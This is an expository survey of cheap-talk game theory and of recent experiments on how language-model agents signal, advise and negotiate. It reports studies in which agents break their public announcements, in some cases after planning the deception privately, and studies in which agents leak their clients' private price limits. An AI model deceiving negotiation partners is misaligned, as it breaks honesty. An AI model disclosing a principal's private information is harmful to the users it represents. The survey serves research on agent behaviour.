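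The bias b is the distance between the actions the two agents would choose if both knew ω. With b = 1/20, the delay agent always wants an extra twentieth of the cluster. Changing the units of either agent's score leaves b the same, so the results below hold without comparing the scores. But the allocator must know b, which is a strong assumption when the agents have different owners.

Exact reports fail in this game. If the allocator believed the delay agent's figure, a delay agent that needed 0.30 would report 0.35. An allocator that expected this would subtract 0.05, and the delay agent would then do better by reporting 0.40. Any code that lets the allocator work out ω exactly fails in the same way, because the delay agent gains by sending the message for a slightly larger need.

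### How many messages the bias allows

Sobel and Crawford proved that in every equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals contains its information. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, later found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and repaired it, so the theorem stands. When all values of ω are equally likely, we can find the intervals with simple algebra. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, use this case to test language models, and their derivation runs as follows:

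1. Suppose there are N messages, each standing for one interval. When the allocator hears a message, its best reservation is the midpoint of that interval.
2. Let t be the cut-off between two neighbouring intervals. A delay agent whose need is exactly t must find the two messages equally good. Otherwise, agents with needs just to one side of t would switch to the other message.
3. This agent wants a reservation of t + b, so t + b must lie halfway between the two midpoints. If the lower interval has length ℓ and the upper one length m, the midpoints are t − ℓ/2 and t + m/2, and the point halfway between them is t + (m−ℓ)/4.
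4. Therefore m = ℓ + 4b. Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b.
5. The N lengths must add up to 1, which gives Nℓ + 2N(N−1)b = 1, where ℓ is now the length of the lowest interval. Since ℓ must be positive, N messages are possible only if 2N(N−1)b is less than 1.

For b = 1/20, the left-hand side is 0.6 with three messages and 1.2 with four, so three is the maximum. The lowest interval has length (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.13, and the next two are longer by 0.2 each time:

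| Message | Needs it covers | What the allocator reserves |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| "Medium" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| "High" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

A smaller bias allows finer messages. A bias of b = 0.01 allows up to seven messages, and b = 0.001 allows up to 22. Two messages require b to be below 1/4, so at 1/4 or above the delay agent cannot tell the allocator anything believable.

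### Why vagueness makes the message credible

Suppose a delay agent needs 0.30 and so aims for 0.35. If it sends "medium", it gets 0.30, which is 0.05 below its target. If it sends "high", it gets 0.73, which is 0.38 above it. A slight exaggeration would serve it better, but the code has no message between "medium" and "high". Telling the truth is therefore its best choice, and the allocator can rely on that without trusting the agent.

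The intervals also have to widen towards the top, because the delay agent has an incentive only to overstate its need. Each higher message must be vague enough that exaggerating would leave the agent worse off.

Vagueness has a price, which both agents pay. The table gives their average losses, each in the agent's own score:

| What the delay agent conveys | Allocator's loss | Delay agent's loss |
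|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.083 | 0.086 |
| One of two messages | 0.023 | 0.026 |
| One of three messages | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| The exact need | 0 | 0.0025 |

Both agents would do best if the delay agent always revealed the exact need. The delay agent's average loss would then be only b², because it would always miss its safety margin by the same small amount. But once it knows tonight's need, it has a reason to exaggerate, and the allocator knows this. A binding commitment to report exactly, like the leader's commitments in Stackelberg games, would solve the problem, but cheap talk doesn't provide one.

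### Babbling is always possible

There is always what economists call a babbling equilibrium, in which messages convey no information. The delay agent sends messages at random, so the allocator ignores them and reserves 0.5, and because the allocator ignores them, the delay agent has no reason to send anything more informative. This equilibrium exists even when b = 0 and the two agents want exactly the same thing.

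Equilibria with every smaller number of messages also exist, so with b = 1/20 there can be one, two or three messages. Sobel and Crawford showed that, under some further assumptions, both agents prefer the equilibrium with the most messages before the sender learns its information. Once the sender has learned it, it may prefer fewer. For example, a delay agent that needs 0.15 wants 0.20. With three messages it gets 0.30, but with two it would get 0.20, because the lower message would then cover needs from 0 to 0.4. The theory gives the limit on what the agents can convey, but it doesn't guarantee that two agents that have never met will reach that limit, or even attach the same meaning to "medium".

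### Language models as biased advisers

People tend to reveal more than the theory predicts. In a 2006 laboratory experiment, Hongbin Cai and Joseph Tao-Yi Wang found that senders conveyed less information as the bias grew, as predicted, but still more than in the most informative equilibrium. Hasani Balyani and colleagues looked for the same pattern in language models.

Each model played the sender. It received ω, the bias b and both payoff rules, and was asked for one short message. The experiment used five levels of bias and 200 values of ω. Some prompts were neutral, others told the model to maximise its own payoff, and others stressed honesty. The main test covered four models and 12,000 messages, and extensions brought the total to eight models and 39,569 calls. The receiver was a statistical program that learned from the logged messages which values of ω went with which message.

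The study scored informativeness from 0, if the messages had no connection with ω, to 1, if they revealed it fully. These are the results under the three basic prompts, without one model that often broke the required format:

| Bias b | Most messages theory allows | Informativeness in theory | Informativeness of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
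| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models' messages revealed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium allows. The messages weren't literally true, since they usually gave a single number, the true value ω plus the bias b. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Telling the models to maximise their payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference.

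This habit harms only a receiver that takes the number at face value, because that receiver chooses ω + b, as the sender wants. A receiver that knows the bias subtracts b and learns ω exactly, as the statistical program did.

The researchers also checked whether the models could have played the equilibrium. When told how many intervals the equilibrium had, the four reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, often stated a correct interval. The strongest of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, did so in 84–99% of its messages. The four other models almost never did. The reasoning models may have recalled the formula, which is standard and probably appears in training data. In a control, the researchers gave the models an impossible number of intervals, two too many. Gemini 3.5 Flash still stated an interval from the true equilibrium in 9–35% of its messages, but no other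 model did so in more than 2%.

Being vague would not have helped the models. The receiver had already learned how each sender talked, so vagueness only lost information. The hint about the number of intervals left the sender worse off in 29 of 32 comparisons. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say their experiment doesn't show what the models would do where vagueness helps the sender.

### Models as receivers

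A receiver in the Crawford–Sobel model discounts each message exactly as much as its knowledge of the sender's motives warrants. Human receivers often fail to do this. Some studies find that they trust biased senders too much, and others find that they discount the messages too heavily.

Language models seem to err towards trust. *Under the Influence* (2026) tested six frontier models on three realistic tasks in which some of the advice they received came from a malicious adviser. All six were susceptible to the malicious advice. The models estimated the adviser's intentions reasonably accurately when asked directly, but they did not use that judgement when they acted. One remedy was to ask the model explicit questions about the adviser first and then feed its answers into its decision.

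The more worrying evidence is that these receivers often failed to correct even for outright malice. When a receiver does correct for a sender's bias, the sender gains nothing by adding that bias to the truth.

### Talk before repeated games

In the Crawford–Sobel model, the sender's message is about a fact it knows. Agents also send messages about what they plan to do, which creates different incentives. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player wants the other to cooperate, regardless of its own plan. A player who plans to defect has as much reason to say "I will cooperate" as one who plans to cooperate, so the message should convey no information.

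*Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lorè and Heydari, 2026) tested this with four small open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Pairs of agents played ten-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with 100 games for each model in each of six settings, such as business or international relations. In half the conditions, each agent sent a one-sentence message before every round. The prompts included a warning that messages were not binding and should be treated with caution.

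The study measured how much the average cooperation rate changed from round to round. Messages made the rate significantly steadier in 17 of the 24 combinations of model and setting, and significantly less steady in none. Lorè and Heydari contrast this with the babbling that theory predicts. That prediction is firm for one round but much weaker for repeated play, where players can reward and punish each other and many equilibria exist.

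Very short messages could do harm. When 50 agents played in a random network and could send only one word to their neighbours, two of the four models became less steady than with no messages.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) is a larger study of the same models, with 19,200 pairs across four games, from the Prisoner's Dilemma to one with no conflict of interest. Agents changed their action between one round and the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Of 96 comparisons, 71 showed significantly steadier play with messages and five showed the reverse, all five in settings described as social or team interactions. With messages, both players also chose the cooperative action 26 to 30 percentage points more often and earned more.

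Agents believing each other may not explain all of this effect. Without messages, two of the models alternated between their two actions almost mechanically. One of them, Qwen, switched at every opportunity in 91.5% of its games, even in games where one action was better regardless of what the partner did. Any extra text might have broken that habit.

Lorè and colleagues replayed the same decisions with different text in place of the partner's latest message. For Qwen, the real message cut expected switching by 12.9 points and irrelevant text cut it by 7.4, so content explained only part of the effect. For Falcon, irrelevant text had about the same effect as the real message. For the other two models, the latest message on its own made almost no difference. In a further test, all four models responded differently to the same standard message depending on what the partner had just done, so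 they did interpret messages in light of behaviour. Lorè and Heydari leave open whether larger models would use the messages to deceive.

### Announcements that models do not keep

Larger models often break their announcements. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine frontier models in six one-round games, including splitting a restaurant bill and fishing from a shared lake. Each model received a public announcement, saw what the other players had announced, and then chose an action in private. On average, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios, and most models' written reasoning showed no awareness of breaking a promise. However, the experimenters had assigned the announcements, so the models had not chosen what to promise.

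In a follow-up, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the agents write their own announcements. Groups of five played ten rounds, and in each round every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. The three models were GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude-Opus-4.6. The rate of broken announcements ranged from 0%, for Claude in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort any player makes, to 98.6%, for Llama in a game about whether to go to a bar that may be crowded. No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Where the rates were highest, the agents had described the deception in their private plans in more than 90% of cases.

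An agent can break its announcement without trying to cheat. In the restaurant game, the diners split the bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish. Groups of GPT agents kept announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one, and each agent earned 2.00. Groups of Llama agents announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one, and earned 2.99 each. Both sets of agents broke nearly all their announcements. In cheap-talk theory, words have no fixed meaning, and a reliably false announcement is as informative as a reliably true one if the listener knows which it is.

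Agents built on different models may interpret the same announcement differently. In mixed groups, some models treated announcements as binding and others did not. The resulting gaps in payoffs appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) found that declared intentions helped the group in a game about sustaining a shared resource, because agents could anticipate each other, but also let agents mislead their neighbours. Explicit permission to deceive made the deception worse, and a record of past actions made the lies less effective.

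The models in these experiments were open about facts and unreliable about promises, but their incentives may explain the difference. The advisers had nothing to gain from hiding ω, while many of the players could profit by breaking their word. No study here tests the same model on both kinds of message with equal stakes.

### Several biased advisers

A receiver that cannot find an unbiased adviser may still do well with several biased ones. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who consults several AI advisers, each with its own objective. Its main condition is that some weighted sum of the advisers' scores, with no negative weights, is close to the user's score, apart from a constant, for every action and state of the world.

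Suppose a doctor consults medical AI systems, each owned by a different drug company. Each system is scored on how good the treatment is, with a bonus when the doctor prescribes its owner's drug. If every relevant company has a system and the bonuses are equal, every prescription triggers exactly one bonus. This adds the same amount to the systems' average score whatever the doctor prescribes, so the average ranks treatments just as the doctor does.

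In the reservation example, whether the condition holds depends on the direction of the advisers' biases. Suppose one adviser wants 0.10 too much and another wants 0.05 too little. With weights of 1/3 and 2/3, the biases cancel, and the weighted sum equals the allocator's score minus a constant. If both advisers want too much, no weights give an exact match, and adding more advisers with the same bias doesn't help.

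The weights do not require a common unit. If an engineer multiplies one adviser's score by ten, dividing its weight by ten restores the match. Nobody has to know the weights, because they appear only in the proof.

The proof assumes that each adviser commits in advance to a rule for conversation, and that the user knows these rules and makes the best use of them. It also assumes that any single adviser could, if it wished, lead the user to the best action. It then goes like this:

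1. Take any equilibrium, and imagine that one adviser switches to the rule that is best for the user. The user learns the best action, and the outcome is the same whichever adviser switched.
2. Because this is an equilibrium, no adviser gains from switching. Each one's score stays the same or falls.
3. The weighted sum of their scores therefore stays the same or falls too.
4. But that sum matches the user's score, so the user cannot gain from the switch either. The user must already be doing as well as with a perfectly aligned adviser.

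If the match is off by at most ε, the user loses at most 2ε. A second version drops the assumption that one adviser could lead the user to the best action. In this version, the user tests all the advisers, then deals only with the best one, so an adviser has to serve the user well to be chosen.

This result requires competition. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a trial in which the defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The judge scores 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor scores 2 for convicting the guilty, 1 for convicting the innocent and 0 for any acquittal. The defence lawyer scores 2 for acquitting the innocent, 1 for acquitting the guilty and 0 for any conviction. The two lawyers' scores add up exactly to the judge's, so the condition holds.

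Suppose each lawyer acts as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor says nothing useful, because a judge who knows only the odds will convict. The defence lawyer says "innocent" whenever that is true, and also half the time when the defendant is guilty. On hearing "innocent", the judge sees even odds and, by assumption, acquits. The judge scores 5/3 on average, compared with 2 under full information. A prosecutor who took the defence into account would behave differently, because revealing the truth would score 4/3 on average and staying silent scores only 2/3.

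To test the condition, Collina and colleagues gave a language model 100 reworded versions of a prompt for rating films and compared its ratings with average human ratings. The best weighted combination had 71–75% less error than the best single version. A plain average did worse than the best single version, so a user cannot simply average the advice. They also computed equilibria for small tables of scores with up to six advisers. The user always did at least as well as the theoretical guarantee, and in most cases adding just a second adviser helped significantly. These results came from calculations, not from AI systems actually competing for a user.

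The guarantee also depends on advisers keeping to their rules. A model whose developer fixed its weights before release fits this assumption fairly well. An agent that remembers earlier conversations and adapts its messages to the user is closer to the sender in the Crawford–Sobel model, and Collina and colleagues leave that case to future work.

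## What exploiting a signal means, and how far AI agents do it

An honest signal can hurt its sender even when the receiver believes it. In the Crawford–Sobel model, the receiver only wants to match its action to the facts. But a receiver that is bargaining over a price or a share can use an honest signal to take more for itself. Exploitation here means using a signal in a way that leaves its sender worse off, by the sender's own score, than if the sender had stayed silent.

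This definition compares two outcomes for the same agent. It doesn't compare the sender's loss with the receiver's gain, so it works even if their scores have no common unit.

### A trade over two issues

Suppose agents A and B must divide a night's processor time and storage space on a cluster. A values all the processor time at 8 and all the storage at 2. B values them at 2 and 8, on its own scale. Half of either resource is worth half as much. If they don't agree, A can run its jobs elsewhere and score 3, so its reservation value, the lowest score at which it would accept a deal, is 3.

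If neither agent knows what the other wants, the obvious agreement is to split both resources equally. Each agent then scores 4 + 1 = 5. If they tell each other which resource matters more to them, A can take all the processor time and B all the storage, and each scores 8.

Now suppose A also reveals that it would accept 3, and B can make a final offer. B works out its best offer like this:

1. Storage is worth 8 to B and only 2 to A, so B keeps all of it.
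2. A must then get its 3 from processor time. All the processor time is worth 8 to A, so B has to give up three-eighths of it.
3. B keeps the other five-eighths, which adds 2 × 5/8 = 1.25 to its score. Its total is 9.25.

A would have scored 5 by staying silent and now scores 3, so B has exploited the signal. The outcome depends on which facts A reveals:

| What A reveals | A's score | B's score |
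|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 |
| Its priorities | 8 | 8 |
| Its reservation value | 3 | 7 |
| Both | 3 | 9.25 |

In the third row, B doesn't know which resource A prefers, so it offers 30% of each, which gives A a value of 3 whatever its priorities are. Priorities create the gain from trade, but revealing the reservation value lets B exploit the sender, because B then knows the least A will accept.

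Revealing priorities also carries some risk. Once B knows that A mainly wants processor time, B can pretend to want it just as much and demand half of it on top of all the storage. If A accepted, A would score 4 and B would score 9. But without knowing A's reservation value, B can't tell whether A would accept or walk away.

An agent can also do badly without being exploited. If A says nothing, and B demands 70% of everything and won't accept less, A may give in and score 3. This is hard bargaining, because no signal from A caused the result. If the two agents swap resources and a power cut then stops the processors, A has had bad luck. And if A reveals its priorities but B bargains it down to a score of 5.5, A gets the smaller share of the gain but still does better than if it had stayed silent.

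With a misreport, the sender gains and the receiver pays. If A falsely claims that it will accept nothing below 8.5, and B believes it, B has to hand over a quarter of the storage and scores 6 instead of 8. (Misreports to a mediator, a trusted program that computes the outcome for both sides, need a different remedy.)

The definition is hard to apply because it depends on what would have happened if the agent had not sent the signal. Experimenters can run the same negotiation with and without the signal, but people who send an agent to bargain for them see only one result.

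### Trading without a common scale

A and B didn't need an exchange rate between their scores to make the swap, because each agent only had to compare what it gave up with what it got. A gave up storage worth 1 and received processor time worth 4. In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord applies the same reasoning to people with conflicting moral views, even those who disagree completely about what is valuable.

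In Ord's first example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering. Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty and thinks animals don't matter morally. They agree that Paul will give up meat and Victoria will give 1% of her income to poverty charities. Each thinks the deal makes the world better, although they have no shared measure for weighing animals against people.

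Even people on opposite sides of an issue can trade. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity. Both would rather send the $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support, than pay for two campaigns that cancel each other out.

The deal can still work if they disagree to some extent about the facts. Suppose each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. To Rebecca, the two campaign donations together are worth the same as $500 for her side alone. She should accept the deal if she thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to her campaign. Christopher can do the same calculation with his own values, and neither needs to know the other's.

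Ord plots such cases on a graph, with an option's value on the first person's moral view along one axis and its value on the second's along the other. One option is the default, or disagreement point. The two people should look for options that both consider better than the default. If there are none, a coin toss between two options may still be better for both, or one person can add a side payment. Coin tosses and side payments require each person to know how strongly they prefer one option to another, but neither scale needs a meaningful zero or unit.

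Without a common scale, nobody can add up the gains. Ord sees no clear way even to average percentage improvements across moral theories, and under many theories the idea of a percentage would not be valid.

Ord also discusses a version of the problem with using silence as a baseline. Victoria needs to trust that Paul is keeping to his diet, which she can partly check. She also needs to trust that he wouldn't have given up meat without the deal. Nobody can check that, and Paul may not know either. Ord calls this counterfactual trust and regards it as a big problem for moral trade, because a contract can't enforce it.

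Even an offer to trade is a signal that others can exploit. If people learn that Victoria will pay them to stop eating meat, someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating it in the hope of being paid to stop. Victoria would then be paying for something she would have had for free if she had said nothing. Ord accepts that such behaviour could use up much of the value of moral trade in some areas, but doubts that it could make things worse overall, because people would stop making offers they strongly believed were doing harm.

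### What shopping agents give away

An AI agent that shops for someone has to express what its user wants. The seller would most like to know the highest price the user would pay, the user's reservation value in money. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, tested whether a seller could work out this price from an ordinary conversation with the user's agent.

The agent shopped for wireless headphones in up to four turns of conversation with a seller's agent, which had five models priced from $49.99 to $399.99. A third agent then read the conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay. All three ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model made by Anthropic.

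The researchers chose six levels of willingness to pay, from $50 to $500, and conveyed each to the buyer's agent in two ways. Half the agents received a description of a consumer with no dollar figure, such as a graduate student on a very tight budget or a serious audiophile. The other half received an exact budget and strict orders to keep it secret. The researchers ran 60 conversations for each combination of level and method, or 720 in all.

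The main result is the slope of the estimates against the true figures. A slope of 1 means that the estimate rises by $100 for every extra $100 the buyer would pay, and a slope of 0 means that the estimate doesn't respond at all:

| What the buyer's agent received | What the estimating agent read | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the consumer | Full conversation | 1.00 |
| Description of the consumer | Conversation without clues to who the buyer was | 0.93 |
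| Description without financial words | Full conversation | 0.85 |
| Secret budget | Full conversation | 0.21 |

The average estimate for the descriptions rose from $88 for the $50 student to $510 for the $500 audiophile, while the average for the secret budgets rose only from $111 to $222.

For the second row, another copy of the model deleted every mention of the buyer's job, lifestyle, possessions and finances. The slope hardly changed, because the agent's questions and its reactions to prices remained. For example, the student's agent debated whether a better pair was worth another $40, while the audiophile's agent asked about driver impedance and did not object to the $399.99 pair. Telling the agent to keep a secret wouldn't help either, since its instructions contain no figure to hide and it is only doing what its user asked.

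The gap between 1.00 and 0.21 probably overstates how well a secret budget protects people. The agents with secret budgets knew nothing else about their users, so they had no character to act out. A real user might well supply both a budget and a description, a combination the experiment did not test.

The estimates may also differ from what a given person would pay. The researchers assigned the "true" figure for each description themselves, and a real graduate student might happily spend $300 on headphones. When the researchers wrote alternative descriptions for the $300 level, the average estimates ranged from $290 for an investment analyst to $480 for an audio engineer. The estimating agent was therefore recovering what a description suggests to another copy of the same model.

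No price changed in this experiment, so it measured leakage, meaning private information that reaches the other side without anyone deciding to disclose it, rather than exploitation. The average estimate was above the assigned figure at all six levels, so a seller who charged everyone their estimated maximum would have priced many buyers out. The seller would first have to learn how much to subtract from the estimates.

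Alavi and Nozari propose three remedies but tested none of them. An intermediary could rewrite the user's description as a generic request before it reaches the agent that talks to the seller. The user's side could present a different persona in each session, which is a simple form of randomised behaviour. Or a service could pool many buyers so that no seller can link a conversation to a person. Each remedy reduces either personalisation or consistency between sessions. For example, an agent that doesn't know its user is an audiophile will ask fewer revealing questions but may buy the wrong headphones.

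### Leaks in group negotiations

*MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 200 tasks that can't be solved unless agents share some information. Each task gives three to seven agents up to ten rounds to agree on a proposal. In one task, the agents negotiate a plan to add renewable power to an electricity grid. One agent acts for a commissioner who needs a quick agreement because of a large project that must stay secret. The agent tells the power company's agent that urgent pressures rule out any delay. This doesn't reveal the project, but it does reveal the time pressure, and a partner who knows about that can hold out for better terms.

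The researchers tested five models under two kinds of instruction. In one, the prompt said exactly which facts to keep private. In the other, the agents had to judge that for themselves. GPT-5 then read each conversation and decided whether a reader could infer each private fact, fully or in part. The table shows the percentage of private facts that leaked:

| Model | Told what to keep private | Not told |
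|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.0% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 31.6% | 35.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.5% | 39.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.7% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4 | 56.0% | 61.4% |

Explicit instructions reduced leakage by only 4 to 10 percentage points. Most of the leaks were hints. When told what to keep private, GPT-5 fully revealed 5% of the facts and hinted at another 20%.

The agents rarely reached agreement. GPT-4 reached full consensus most often, in 13.5% of tasks without explicit instructions, while Claude and Llama never reached it. Juneja and colleagues also scored the latest proposal in each negotiation by how many of the task's requirements it met, and this score tended to rise with leakage. One would expect this, because the researchers designed the tasks so that agents needed some of the private facts to find a workable deal.

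The leakage rates may therefore include both leaks that helped the group find a solution, as sharing A's priorities did in the two-issue trade, and leaks that gave a partner an advantage. The agents' instructions set a penalty for each leak, but the benchmark did not measure whether any partner used the leaked fact to get better terms.

### What one sentence can cost

The loss from a leak is easier to measure if the other side always reacts the same way. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) had 17 open-weight models negotiate refunds, bills and private sales on behalf of a simulated person. Each model had access to the lowest offer this person would accept. The other side was a fixed program, so Liu could replay a negotiation with one sentence added and compare the results. The definition of exploitation requires this comparison with silence.

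A simple rule-based agent that kept its limit secret captured 70% of the available gain on average. When it followed the same strategy but added one sentence stating its limit, it captured none. Liu then added such a sentence to the first message of two language models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5 4B. In negotiations that ended in a deal with or without the sentence, and where the model hadn't already revealed its limit, the sentence reduced what the models captured by about 30% of the available gain.

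Language models often volunteer their client's limit. Disclosure rates among the 17 models ranged from 2% to 80% of negotiations. In one case, an agent asked an internet provider for a $165 credit and added that its client would file a complaint if she got less than $145. The provider's side settled at exactly $145. All but one of the models disclosed the limit more often than they accepted an offer below it. The exception was the smallest, Qwen3.5 0.8B, which disclosed the limit in only 2% of negotiations but agreed to terms worse than the limit in 26%.

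Liu tried prompting on only one model, Qwen3.5 9B, and it did not solve the problem. A checklist of the agent's duties had no clear effect on how often the agent did its job without a breach. Another prompt, designed to make the agent loyal, reduced breaches but also cut the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 59% to 26%.

These losses are a worst case because Liu wrote the program to offer exactly the other side's limit once it learns it, and never to move from that offer. The experiment measures how much an agent loses by disclosing its limit to a partner that exploits it fully, but not how often AI agents behave that way. Liu cites work by Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone and colleagues as evidence that language models frequently fail to exploit a reservation value that they know.

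That protects the buyer only weakly, because a seller doesn't have to let a language model set the price. The seller could have a model estimate the most the buyer would pay from the conversation, as Alavi and Nozari did, and then apply a pricing rule as simple as Liu's. Neither experiment combined these steps, but doing so would take little engineering.

### Knowing what the partner wants

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested what language models do with accurate information about a partner when nobody tells them how to use it. Two agents negotiated the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, delivery date, warranty and colour. Each agent had its own randomly drawn weights for these terms. In some negotiations, one or both agents' prompts included a summary of which terms were critical, important or flexible for the other side.

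The main experiments used Qwen3-235B-A22B, and the researchers repeated them with DeepSeek-R1. Both are open-weight models from 2025. Each set-up had 100 negotiations. The researchers rescaled each agent's score so that 0 is the point at which it would walk away and 1 is its ideal contract:

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
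| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

An agent that made full strategic use of its information would push its partner down to the lowest score the partner would accept, as B did to A. The agents did nothing like this. When only the seller knew the buyer's priorities, the seller's score was 0.044 lower and the buyer's was 0.069 higher than when those priorities were secret.

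The averages leave out negotiations that failed. If each failure counts as 0, the buyer's average barely changes, from 0.57 to 0.56, and the seller's falls from 0.39 to 0.31. The failure rate also varies between runs, since 13% of negotiations failed in the set-up with no information but 5% failed when the researchers ran it again for a second experiment. It is therefore uncertain whether the buyer gained, but the information did not help the seller who had it, whether or not failures are counted.

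The agents' written reasoning shows that they understood their partners. By the middle of a negotiation, more than 70% of informed buyers' stated beliefs about the seller's main priorities were correct. Informed sellers took longer to reach that level, but they were also much more accurate than sellers without the information.

Sellers mostly moved their offers towards what they thought the buyer wanted, usually without gaining anything on the terms that mattered most to themselves. When a seller gave up its preferred car model or interior, the final price was within about $1,000 of the price when the buyer gave way instead. Buyers tended to hold back on the terms they thought the seller cared about. The final price followed the first price either side proposed and had little to do with how much either cared about price.

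Cosentino and colleagues tried to correct this by making each agent state, before every offer, what it would give up and what it wanted in return. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the deals did not get more efficient. Among informed agents, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%.

A leak therefore harms its sender only if the partner notices the information, works out a demand that takes advantage of it, and holds to that demand for several rounds. The car sellers and the agent that read the headphone conversations both noticed the information, but the sellers then gave things away.

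The car experiment covers only part of the danger, because its agents learned each other's priorities but not each other's reservation values, which they could have used to decide when to stop conceding. Knowing each other's priorities should let both sides gain. When both agents knew them, their deals did come closer to Pareto efficiency, but the buyer got the benefit. A model that uses priorities poorly might still be able to exploit a statement like "my client will pay up to $300".

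### When one side has the stronger agent

Stronger models than these may bargain better. Some evidence comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a December 2025 experiment in which 69 of the company's employees traded real goods through AI agents. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell and buy, and an agent with a $100 budget then traded on their behalf for a week without checking back. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

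In the one market whose deals counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Across the four markets, an Opus agent sold the same item for an average of $2.68 more than a Haiku agent, and paid an average of $2.45 less when buying. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In the mixed markets, people with Opus agents completed about two more deals each. One lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with an Opus agent and $35 with a Haiku agent.

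The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku agents 4.06. Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced which, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance.

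This may be partly because participants can't see the price a better agent would have got. Exploitation can be hard to notice too, since the sender of a signal never sees the deal they would have got by staying silent. Someone who receives a little more than their minimum has no obvious reason to complain.

However, the results do not show that Opus exploited any signals, because Anthropic didn't measure what the Haiku agents revealed or whether their partners used it. When selling the ruby, the Opus agent asked for $60 and several bidders pushed the price up, while the Haiku agent asked for $40 and came down. That looks like better bargaining, and it fits the car experiment, where the first price largely determined the final one.

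In one exchange, a seller's agent apparently did not exploit a leak. An agent buying a bicycle for a participant called Rowan advertised that it had up to $100 to spend. An agent selling a folding bike could have asked for close to $100, but it asked for about $75 and settled for $65. Both agents ran on Opus, so a stronger model does not automatically take advantage of what it learns. Still, nobody knows what the seller's agent would have asked for if Rowan's agent had not revealed its budget.

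Participants could not make up for a weaker agent by telling it to negotiate hard. Some gave this instruction, and it had no statistically significant effect on whether their items sold, what they paid, or the prices they got after adjusting for their higher asking prices.

A more controlled sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), also found that the model mattered more than the instructions. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about their taste in reading, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. Participants also ranked ten books so the researchers could check how accurately the agents represented their tastes. Across pairs of these books, the agent agreed with its user about which was better 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

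According to Anthropic, the agents traded well with what they knew, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented. An agent that is wrong about its user's priorities can't signal them accurately, and it may turn down a swap that both people would have liked. Telling the agent more would help, but it would also give the agent more information that it could leak.

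## Choosing a joint outcome without a common unit

Agents that don't want to reveal their preferences to each other can report them to a trusted mediator. The mediator has to turn scores with no common unit into one decision, and economists and computer scientists have proposed several rules for this. Under each rule, some ways of rescaling the scores don't change the decision, so an agent gains nothing by distorting its report in those ways. But an agent can still benefit by misreporting information that does affect the decision.

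### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The best-known argument for adding up scores comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Suppose the mediator ranks gambles by the same axioms that von Neumann and Morgenstern applied to individuals. Suppose also that it never departs from a view that all the agents share, including the view that two outcomes are equally good. Harsanyi's theorem is that the mediator must then be maximising a weighted sum of the agents' scores:

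1. If two gambles give every agent the same average score, no agent prefers either one, so the mediator can't prefer one either. Its own score for a gamble therefore depends only on the agents' scores.
2. A coin toss between two gambles gives each agent the average of its two scores. It must also give the mediator the average of the mediator's two scores.
3. Only a linear function turns averages into averages in this way. The mediator's score is therefore w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ and so on, plus a constant, where u₁ is the first agent's score and w₁ is its weight.

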